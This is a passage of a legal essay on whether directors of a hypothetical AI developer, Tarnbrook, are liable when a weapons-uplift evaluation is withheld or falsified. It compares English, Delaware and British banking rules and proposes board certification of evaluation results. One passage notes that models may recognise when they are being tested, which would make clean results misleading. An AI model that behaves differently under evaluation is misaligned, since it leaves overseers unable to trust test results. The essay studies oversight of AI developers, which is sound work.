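| Director | Report due, none sent | No reporting rule | False report sent | False report sent after a public resignation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Clear breach | Clear breach | Clear breach | Clear breach |
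| Chair of safety committee | Clear breach | Probable breach | Arguable | Clear breach |
| Machine-learning researcher | Probable breach | Arguable | Arguable | Probable breach |
| Former finance director | Probable breach | Doubtful | Probably no breach | Probable breach |

If Tarnbrook has no rule about reporting evaluations to the board, the claimant has to prove that a reasonable board would have made one. WilmerHale's advice would help the claimant, because it tells boards to set up escalation procedures and receive information about incidents even at companies that only use AI. The chair has the weakest defence, because designing the committee's reports was her job. The researcher knows that serious developers run weapons tests, so he had a reason to ask for the results. The former finance director could say that she trusted the committee to raise anything important, and a court might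 well accept that. The missing rule doesn't help the chief executive, because in the Star case the court rejected Martin's argument that she only had to report what the board had requested.

Now suppose the rule exists and a report arrives on time, but the chief executive has changed the number of successful volunteers from eleven to two, so the model appears to give almost no help. The former finance director reads the report, asks whether the testers are satisfied, and hears that they are. She is in much the same position as the directors in Continental, and the claim against her probably fails.

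The researcher remembers that the figure was five in last year's trial of a weaker model with the same safeguards. A stronger model should not normally do so much worse, and somebody with his training ought to have asked why. He might have accepted a good explanation, such as that the exercise was harder this year. If he never asked, he may have breached his duty, even though the brewery's finance director was entitled to miss the discrepancy.

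Whether the chair is in breach depends on whether she should have heard from the testers directly. A former inspector might be expected to distrust a safety summary written by the person who wants to switch the system on. But every board relies on executives for most of its papers, and requiring direct contact in every case would go further than Justice Lee did. Being deceived is not a complete defence for her, though. In Westmid Packing, which the Court of Appeal considered in Lexi, Lord Woolf held that directors whom a colleague had "dazzled, manipulated and deceived" had breached their duties by letting it happen. Those directors had let one man run the company. If Tarnbrook's chief executive is a founder whom nobody contradicts, all three non-executives are uncomfortably close to the same position.

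The resignation largely removes that defence. A month before the meeting, the head of safety leaves and writes publicly that Tarnbrook is ignoring its own tests. By the time the false report arrives, every director has seen a warning sign about both its subject and its sender, and following it up takes no technical skill. One of them should have asked the former head of safety what she meant. Her duty of confidentiality would not have stopped her from answering, because she owed it to Tarnbrook and the board would have been asking on Tarnbrook's behalf.

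The closest precedent is Finelist, where North spoke only to the people accused. The directors could argue that his warning was specific while hers was vague, and that people leave AI companies on bad terms for many reasons, some personal. That would be a fair reason not to stop the release over a social media post, but it would not be a good reason to avoid telephoning her. The call would also settle the fourth premise, since she knew the true figure was eleven.

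### How much of the £20 billion a claim could reach

A section 174 claim recovers the company's loss, which can be very different from the public's. In *Weavering Capital (UK) Ltd & Anor v Peterson & Ors*, the investors' money was in the fund, but the claimant was the management company, and Proudman J pointed out that its loss was what it owed the fund under an indemnity. Tarnbrook's loss, leaving aside its own lost business, is the £500 million it paid. Suppose the directors have £200 million of liability insurance and little money of their own.

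| | Amount | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the public | £20 billion | 100% |
| Tarnbrook's loss, the most it could claim | £500 million | 2.5% |
| Insurance available to pay the claim | £200 million | 1% |
| Extra money for victims if Tarnbrook stays solvent | £0 | 0% |

The last row is zero because the £200 million would go to Tarnbrook, which has already settled with the victims. The victims' claims against Tarnbrook might have been stronger if the attacker had also used a rival's model. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that, in limited circumstances, English law holds a careless party liable for materially contributing to a harm even if its contribution was neither necessary nor sufficient. The Taskforce saw no reason in principle why this rule could not apply to AI.

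Even the £200 million is optimistic, because the policy would probably also have to cover the directors' legal costs, as it did in the BHS case. Mondaq reports that some insurers now want to exclude "any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI" from directors' policies, while others charge more to include it. An exclusion that broad would leave an AI developer's directors with very little cover.

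Policies also usually exclude proven dishonesty, so if the chief executive falsified the report, the insurer might refuse to cover the one director who was clearly in breach. The claimant would then have to recover the money from his personal wealth, which for a founder might consist mostly of Tarnbrook shares that had just lost much of their value. In the original version of the facts, the former finance director could face a judgment for the full £500 million alongside the others, because each of them could have prevented the same loss. She could ask the court to make the chief executive contribute. Mrs Peterson's claim for a contribution from Dabhia failed because she was more to blame than he was. The former finance director has a stronger case, but she could recover only what the chief executive has left.

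Real developers' cover suggests £200 million is a reasonable guess. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the matter put the figure much lower. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, and has disclosed rising costs for directors' insurance (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

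If a court instead held Tarnbrook liable for the whole £20 billion, the company would collapse, and the directors' potential liability would rise from 2.5% of the harm to all of it. But a claim against the directors would add little to what the victims receive. Suppose Tarnbrook has £2 billion of assets and no creditors except the victims. Without the claim, the victims receive 10p for every pound they lost. If the liquidator wins and the insurer pays its full £200 million, they receive 11p, less the cost of the lawsuit.

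## Other standards for board oversight and what they add

Tarnbrook's non-executives would probably be safer from liability in Delaware. Under section 174 they were in probable or clear breach because they approved a release without the report they were due under their company's framework. A Delaware court would ask whether they had acted in bad faith, and forgetting to chase a report usually isn't bad faith. Delaware law governs the boards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, so this difference matters more in practice than anything in section 174. Two British rules, one for senior bankers and one for directors who approve company accounts, deal more directly with information that never reaches the people in charge.

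### Why Delaware requires bad faith

Delaware's rule on board oversight is named after Caremark, a health-care company that got into serious legal trouble over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 the judge, Chancellor William Allen, approved a modest settlement and explained that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable system for getting important information to the board. He also warned that a claim that directors had failed to do this was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

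The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in 2006 in Stone v Ritter, after a bank paid $50 million over its employees' failure to comply with anti-money-laundering law. Directors are liable if they never set up any reporting system, or set one up but consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the claimant must show that "the directors knew that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations", according to the judgment as reproduced by Compliance Week. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* explains that the court treated good faith as a condition of the duty of loyalty, even where the director has no conflict of interest.

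Calling the duty one of loyalty matters in practice because Delaware companies can exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. In Smith v Van Gorkom (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting with almost no preparation. *Cooking Caremark*, an article from Louisiana State University's law review, describes how the decision came when insurance for directors was already in crisis and stoked fears that companies would struggle to find directors. The legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of the state's corporation law, which lets a company put a clause in its charter removing or limiting its directors' liability in damages, except for breaches of loyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law, improper personal benefits and unlawful dividends. The law firm Stradley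 Ronon sets out the text.

These clauses are now common in Delaware, but an English company cannot exempt its directors at all. Under a 2015 Delaware ruling, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, a director with this protection can have a damages claim dismissed at the outset unless the claimant pleads facts suggesting disloyalty or bad faith. Since 2022 Delaware companies have also been able to exempt senior officers from claims that shareholders bring for themselves, but not from claims brought on the company's behalf.

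There is a reasonable case for letting shareholders waive claims for directors' carelessness, since the money is theirs and they may prefer a board that takes risks to one that fears liability. The case is weaker when a company's mistakes could kill people who own no shares in it. Those people would not receive the damages under English law either, so a Delaware waiver deprives them only of the deterrent effect that liability has on directors.

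They also don't gain much from OpenAI's and Anthropic's status as public benefit corporations. Delaware's statute gives the people who stand to benefit no right to sue, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose.

### Listeria at an ice-cream maker

Delaware claims of this kind nearly always failed until 2019, when the state's Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. The facts, which Chief Justice Strine (2019) took from the shareholder's complaint, resemble those of a withheld evaluation.

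Blue Bell made little except ice cream. In 2013 it had five positive tests for listeria, a bacterium that can kill, and in 2014 it had ten. Some were consecutive positives from an outside laboratory, which suggested that cleaning was not working. Managers received these results. The minutes of the board's 2014 meetings do not mention listeria, and their only reference to sanitation is a remark in September that a recent outside audit "went well". On 19 February 2015, days after Texas health officials had told the company about positive tests on its products, the board met and again did not discuss listeria. Four days later Blue Bell began recalling ice cream. Three people died, and the company recalled everything in April, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers.

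The lower court dismissed the claim against the directors, reasoning that Blue Bell had manuals, government inspections and outside auditors, and that the shareholder was merely complaining that these controls had not worked. The Supreme Court reversed because the information from all these controls went to management. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to pass on important reports. Strine accepted that managers had told the directors about "operational issues", but thought this proved nothing because it happens at every company's board meetings. For a company that sold one product, the safety of that product was "mission critical", and the directors had to make some effort to hear about it.

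The Blue Bell decision helps a claimant against an AI developer in a way that the English cases do not. The directors had not ignored a particular warning, and the court did not need to decide what a competent director would have asked. At that stage of the case, it was enough that they appeared to have made no effort to oversee the company's most obvious danger. An AI developer's board that had no arrangement for hearing about weapons tests would be in a similar position, even if staff ran excellent tests and METR published a summary.

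The shareholder had also read the minutes before he sued. Delaware gives shareholders with a proper purpose a right to inspect certain company records, which still include board minutes and papers after the state narrowed the right in 2025. An English shareholder has no equivalent right to see board minutes, and could easily know that something had gone wrong but not whether anyone had told the directors. Giving English shareholders that right would help a claim under section 174 more than most changes to the wording of the duty.

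### Boeing and McDonald's

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board, after software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the nose down. In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) let shareholders proceed with claims both that the directors had no reporting system for airplane safety and that they ignored a red flag. None of the board's five committees had safety in its charter. The audit committee dealt with risk, but according to the shareholders it never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the aircraft's development until regulators grounded it.

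Zurn acknowledged that the dead and their families were the primary victims, but the lawsuit concerned what she called the "second wave of harm", the billions of dollars that Boeing and its investors had lost. The directors settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra reported, and insurers paid the money to Boeing. The settlement was far larger than any sum English directors have had to pay for a safety failure, but it did not compensate the families.

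In 2023 a Delaware judge extended the duty of oversight to officers, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. The judge held that the company's head of human resources, who was not a director, had a duty to oversee his own department and report red flags upwards. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, an Oxford law blog post, Matera reads the case as requiring officers to escalate credible warnings instead of suppressing them. A head of testing who was senior enough to count as an officer would owe this duty in Delaware, whereas section 174 would not apply to her. But officers are still liable only if they act in bad faith. An officer who did not report a weapons result because he sincerely thought the sample was too small would have a much better defence in Delaware than Star's executives had in Australia.

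In Blue Bell and Boeing, the judges had to assume that the shareholders' factual allegations were true and decided only that the cases could continue, so neither decision shows what a trial would have found.

### A withheld evaluation in Delaware

Strine listed the arrangements that usually defeat these claims: a relevant committee, a standing rule requiring managers to report to the board, or the board's use of outside monitors. He also cited Desimone v Barrows (2007), in which a judge dismissed a claim over the backdating of share options even though managers had hidden it from the audit committee. If Tarnbrook were a Delaware company and its chief executive had falsified the report, the non-executives would almost certainly win.

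The directors would probably also win in the original story, where no report arrived and nobody asked for it. Tarnbrook had a reporting rule, and breaking it once looks like carelessness. A Delaware court requires something closer to a sustained failure. If the board had approved five releases in a row without a report, a judge might infer that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

If Tarnbrook never had a reporting rule, the claim against the former finance director is doubtful under section 174. In Delaware, however, this version of the facts is the strongest for the claimant because it most resembles Blue Bell. The claim would also cover the whole board at once, which helps a shareholder who must show that a majority of the directors are too exposed to liability to decide fairly whether the company should sue.

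Delaware law also gives directors a reason to create a safety committee and a reporting schedule, because these are their best protection there, whereas a vague framework can protect them under section 174. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's rule that executives send Risk Reports to the board would each help considerably in defeating a claim that no oversight system existed. Delaware judges mostly decline to ask whether the system works well. A board whose committee met, took notes and understood very little would therefore be reasonably safe from liability in Delaware, whereas an English judge could ask whether the committee's members were competent to sit on it.

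### How lawyers have applied Caremark to AI

Stanford Law School's post *The Ungovernable Machine* considers how a court might apply Marchand to an AI developer, which none had done when it was published. It focuses on recursive self-improvement, defined as AI that durably changes the mechanisms by which it improves, gets better at doing so with each round, and does this with little human approval. It says the safety of such a system could plausibly count as "mission critical". It also warns that Marchand involved immediate physical danger in a heavily regulated industry, and that Delaware judges have not automatically extended it to software risks.

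The post's boldest argument is about bad faith. Logging every change that a system makes to itself and hiring people who can read the logs are both expensive, so a company that goes without has made a deliberate economic choice, and its failure looks less like an oversight. But an engineer or a chief technology officer may have made that choice, and a claimant has to show what the directors knew. The post's conclusion largely reflects this: the case for bad faith is strongest where directors went ahead after being warned that a design would make the system impossible to monitor. Those directors would also be in breach of section 174.

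The SolarWinds litigation is a further obstacle for claimants. Hackers used the company's software updates to get into the networks of thousands of its customers, including US federal agencies. The Delaware courts dismissed a claim that its directors had neglected cybersecurity because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. Delaware judges have also been reluctant to apply the oversight duty to business risks that involve no breach of the law. California's SB 53 helps claimants because it turns some of a developer's safety promises into legal obligations. A board that ignores those obligations is ignoring the law, which Delaware judges take more seriously than a bad business decision.

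In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI changes the evidence used to judge board oversight but not the legal standard. Companies increasingly use AI to decide which problems to report to people. If the system misses a problem, the directors cannot have consciously ignored a warning they never received. But they can be at fault for ignoring signs that the monitoring has failed, such as fewer alerts while regulators and whistle-blowers are reporting more trouble.

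Matera's approach is also useful for evaluations. A series of clean results is a warning about the test if strong models have saturated it or can recognise when they are being tested. The approach gives a board reason to question the test before it has any reason to doubt the model. But directors have to know roughly what a healthy pattern of results looks like, and the bad-faith standard does little to make them learn this.

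Meson, a corporate lawyer at a New York investment bank, went further in a June 2026 article, arguing that any decision to build or deploy AI can engage the oversight duty before the system is switched on. He expects courts to measure companies against the voluntary risk-management framework published by NIST, the US standards agency, though he accepts that few judges have done so yet. His article is mainly for companies that buy AI, and for most of them the claim is too broad, because the duty concerns a company's central risks and a scheduling tool is not one of them. The claim fits a frontier developer much better.

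Some European writers would put more into the duty of care itself. Montagnani and Passador's *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* (2026) describes an emerging "AI due care", which includes technological literacy and anticipating risks. It presents this as a new reading of existing duties, aimed at large companies that use AI. Section 174 already requires most of this, through the competence expected of anyone who does the director's job. The paper's more interesting point is its warning that companies could comply with the EU's AI Act by producing documents instead of exercising judgement.

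Some of this writing treats the different standards as one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites section 174, Australian law and Caremark in one footnote for the view that directors ought to know about AI agents that staff use without approval. The English and Australian authorities support that view. Caremark does not, because "ought to have known" describes carelessness, which is not enough for liability under Caremark. Blycha and colleagues have their own legal registry for AI agents to promote, so they have some interest in describing directors' exposure as wide.

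Their paper also records that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The state has yet to prove this. The lawsuit matters to a Delaware claimant whatever its outcome, because directors can no longer say that nobody had raised the subject. If the board changed nothing after reading the complaint, a claimant could accuse it of consciously ignoring a red flag much more easily than in June.

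### Named managers in British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers because responsibility was spread across committees and no individual seemed responsible for any particular decision. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers regime, which began in March 2016 for banks and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. People need a regulator's approval before starting in the most important jobs. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and a bank must keep a map of who is in charge of what.

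The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, enforce the Senior Managers Regime. Either can fine a senior manager, or restrict or ban them from such work, if the firm broke a rule in an area they were responsible for and they did not take the steps that someone in the job could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped that requirement before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they did not.

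The best example for AI is TSB's move of its customers' accounts to a new IT platform in April 2018. Many customers could not use their accounts properly, and the problems took until December to clear up. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, and in April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 after a discount for settling. A company in the same group as TSB's owner had built the platform with many subcontractors and had confirmed that everything was ready. The PRA found that Abarca had not ensured that TSB properly checked this.

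He had not hidden anything, and no shareholder had to show that his carelessness caused a loss. The regulator did not have to decide whether he was a director. A similar regime for developers would reach Tarnbrook's head of safety as well as the chief executive. Her statement of responsibilities could include making sure that the board sees every weapons result, and emailing the chief executive would then not be enough. This would be a heavy burden on her because she depends on the chief executive for her job, so it would be unfair to impose it without giving her a protected route to the directors. Banking regulators have some record of protecting such routes. In 2018 they fined the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistle-blower.

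In a bank, the committee chair who never calls a meeting also could not argue that a court should judge her only by the functions she had carried out, because the chairs of the board and its main committees are senior managers with written responsibilities. Most other non-executives fall outside the senior manager rules, which seems roughly right for directors who spend a few days a month on the company.

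In July 2025 the Treasury proposed making the regime lighter by removing from statute the rules under which firms certify less senior staff, leaving the regulators to design something simpler, and by cutting the number of jobs that need approval in advance. At the same time, the regulators consulted on smaller changes, such as giving firms more time when a senior manager leaves suddenly, which they planned to finalise in 2026. The larger changes need legislation. The proposals would keep the central rule that named people must take reasonable steps. The complaints were mostly about delay and paperwork, and a regime for a handful of AI developers could avoid much of both by covering perhaps five or six people at each.

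A liability regime for frontier AI could not borrow the banking model unchanged. Under that model a manager is liable only when the firm has broken a rule, and Britain has neither binding safety rules for frontier developers nor a regulator to enforce them. The AI Security Institute cannot fine anybody or approve appointments.

### A duty to certify

Section 418 of the Companies Act is a much smaller measure that could be copied without creating a regulator. If a company is audited, the directors' annual report must state that, so far as each director is aware, there is no information relevant to the audit that the auditor lacks. It must also state that each director has taken all the steps that a director ought to take to find relevant information and make sure that the auditor has it.

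The second half is unusual because it makes directors state in writing that they have looked. Under section 418(4), they must make whatever enquiries of fellow directors and the auditor, and take whatever other steps, their duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence requires. This is the standard in section 174, so a finance director has to look harder than a director without a financial background. A director commits an offence if the statement is false and the director knew this or was reckless about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to stop the board approving the report. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

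A worrying evaluation would seldom count as relevant audit information unless it threatened the company's finances. But the same wording would work well for evaluations if Parliament, or a developer in its own framework, made three changes.

It would have to define the information broadly enough to include results that executives are tempted to leave out. "Relevant evaluation information" could mean any result suggesting that a model may give real help to somebody trying to cause mass harm, even if the test was small or staff consider it unfinished. If the definition did not cover small or unfinished tests, Tarnbrook's chief executive could sign honestly, because he thought a trial of forty people did not count.

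Section 418 is meant to stop directors withholding information from auditors, but here the concern is that executives might withhold an evaluation from directors. America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a better model for this. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in financial controls and any fraud involving managers. Similarly, an AI developer's chief executive and head of safety could certify to the board that they have given it all relevant evaluation information. Each non-executive would then state that they know of no such information that the board has not seen, and that they have made the enquiries they ought to have made.

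The third change would be to require the statement before each release, because an annual one would be too infrequent for a company that releases a model every few weeks. It would also require one at fixed intervals, perhaps quarterly, to cover models that the company never plans to release, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

If Tarnbrook had followed this rule in March, the chief executive would have had to either disclose a result in his inbox or sign a false statement about it. Some people would lie, but fewer than would stay quiet, and the lie would be easy to prove. The head of safety would have seen that the form was untrue. The non-executives would have had to ask her, before signing, whether any test had worried her, and she would have told them about the trial.

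The statement would itself give directors a reason to ask that does not depend on the answer. The Australian regulator lost ASIC v Bekier because it could not find such a reason. The statement also removes most of the advantage of staying ignorant, because every director must confirm having asked.

An evaluation statement would not help if nobody had run the test, or if the staff who ran it misunderstood the result. Such statements can also become routine. Section 418 statements use almost identical wording from one company to the next, and the law required one in the accounts that Carillion published about ten months before it collapsed. Prosecutions seem to be very rare. An evaluation statement would be more useful if each director had to list whom they had asked and when, because it is harder to make up a conversation than to approve standard wording.

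California considered a related measure in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to submit an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. That statement would have gone to the state, not the board, and could have been signed by an executive who had withheld a result from the directors.

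### The standards compared

The last row describes the evaluation statement proposed above, assuming that Parliament gave it the same penalties as section 418.

| Standard | Fault required | Who enforces it | Whose loss counts | If the board was not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 174 | Carelessness | The company, its liquidator or, rarely, a shareholder | The company's | Breach if a diligent director would have asked |
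| Delaware oversight duty | Bad faith | Mostly shareholders, on the company's behalf | The company's | Liability if the directors never tried to set up reporting, seldom otherwise |
| Senior Managers regime | Failure to take reasonable steps | Financial regulators | Nobody need have lost money | The manager responsible for the information may be liable |
| Section 418 | A knowingly or recklessly false statement | Prosecutors | Nobody need have lost money | No offence by directors who honestly looked |
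| Evaluation statement | The same as section 418 | Prosecutors | Nobody need have lost money | An executive who certified falsely is liable; directors must show whom they asked |

None of these rules compensates the public, but the regulator's and the prosecutor's rules cover near misses, even if the company has lost no money and no shareholder has taken an interest. Section 174 requires more competence of the ordinary director than the other standards do. A combined approach would use the statement to ensure that directors receive the results, and section 174 to judge what they did with them.

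### Objections to personal liability

The Delaware legislature exempted directors because it feared that good people would refuse to serve, and that those who did would turn down worthwhile risks. English law reformers dismissed a similar worry in the 1990s, but Delaware's was stronger because it followed an actual judgment, Van Gorkom, and a shortage of insurance. However, directors after Van Gorkom feared unlimited damages for a business decision, and Abarca's fine was small by comparison. A capped fine for directors who fail to inform themselves, with no liability for decisions made on full information, would preserve most of what the exemption was meant to protect.

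There is also some evidence from banking. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the Senior Managers regime, about 95% of responding firms thought it had improved individual behaviour, though this figure may overstate the improvement because firms have reason to be polite to their regulator. It is also hard to find signs that British banks cannot fill their boards.

Another objection is that personal liability produces paperwork. Directors who fear a lawsuit hire advisers, lengthen the minutes and ask for reports they do not read. Montagnani and Passador's worry about performative oversight therefore applies to any rule that depends on documents. Delaware's approach is the most vulnerable because it gives so much weight to the existence of a committee. Section 174 is less vulnerable because a judge can ask whether the directors understood what they received. Written records are still useful, however.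 The Blue Bell claim survived because the minutes showed no regular board discussion of food safety, and a board that has to record its questions will sometimes realise that it is not asking any.

Some prefer to hold the company liable and leave it to discipline its own managers, which works for harms the company can afford but badly for a catastrophe. A company cannot pay more than it has, and an executive whose shares will be worth either a fortune or nothing may accept the gamble. Personal penalties do not make up the shortfall, but they apply before the disaster and to people whom the company's insolvency does not protect.

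Perhaps the hardest objection to any national scheme is that companies can move. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, switched its registration from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas has since allowed companies to require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before they sue on the company's behalf. If England alone made AI directors liable for ignorance, developers would have one more reason to keep their important boards elsewhere. Legislators can avoid this weakness by attaching the duty to the sale or use of the model in their territory instead of to the company's place of registration, as California and the EU have done with their safety rules. Britain's banking regulators do something similar when they require approval for senior managers of foreign banks' London branches. A foreign developer that wanted British customers would then have to name somebody responsible for what its board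 was told.
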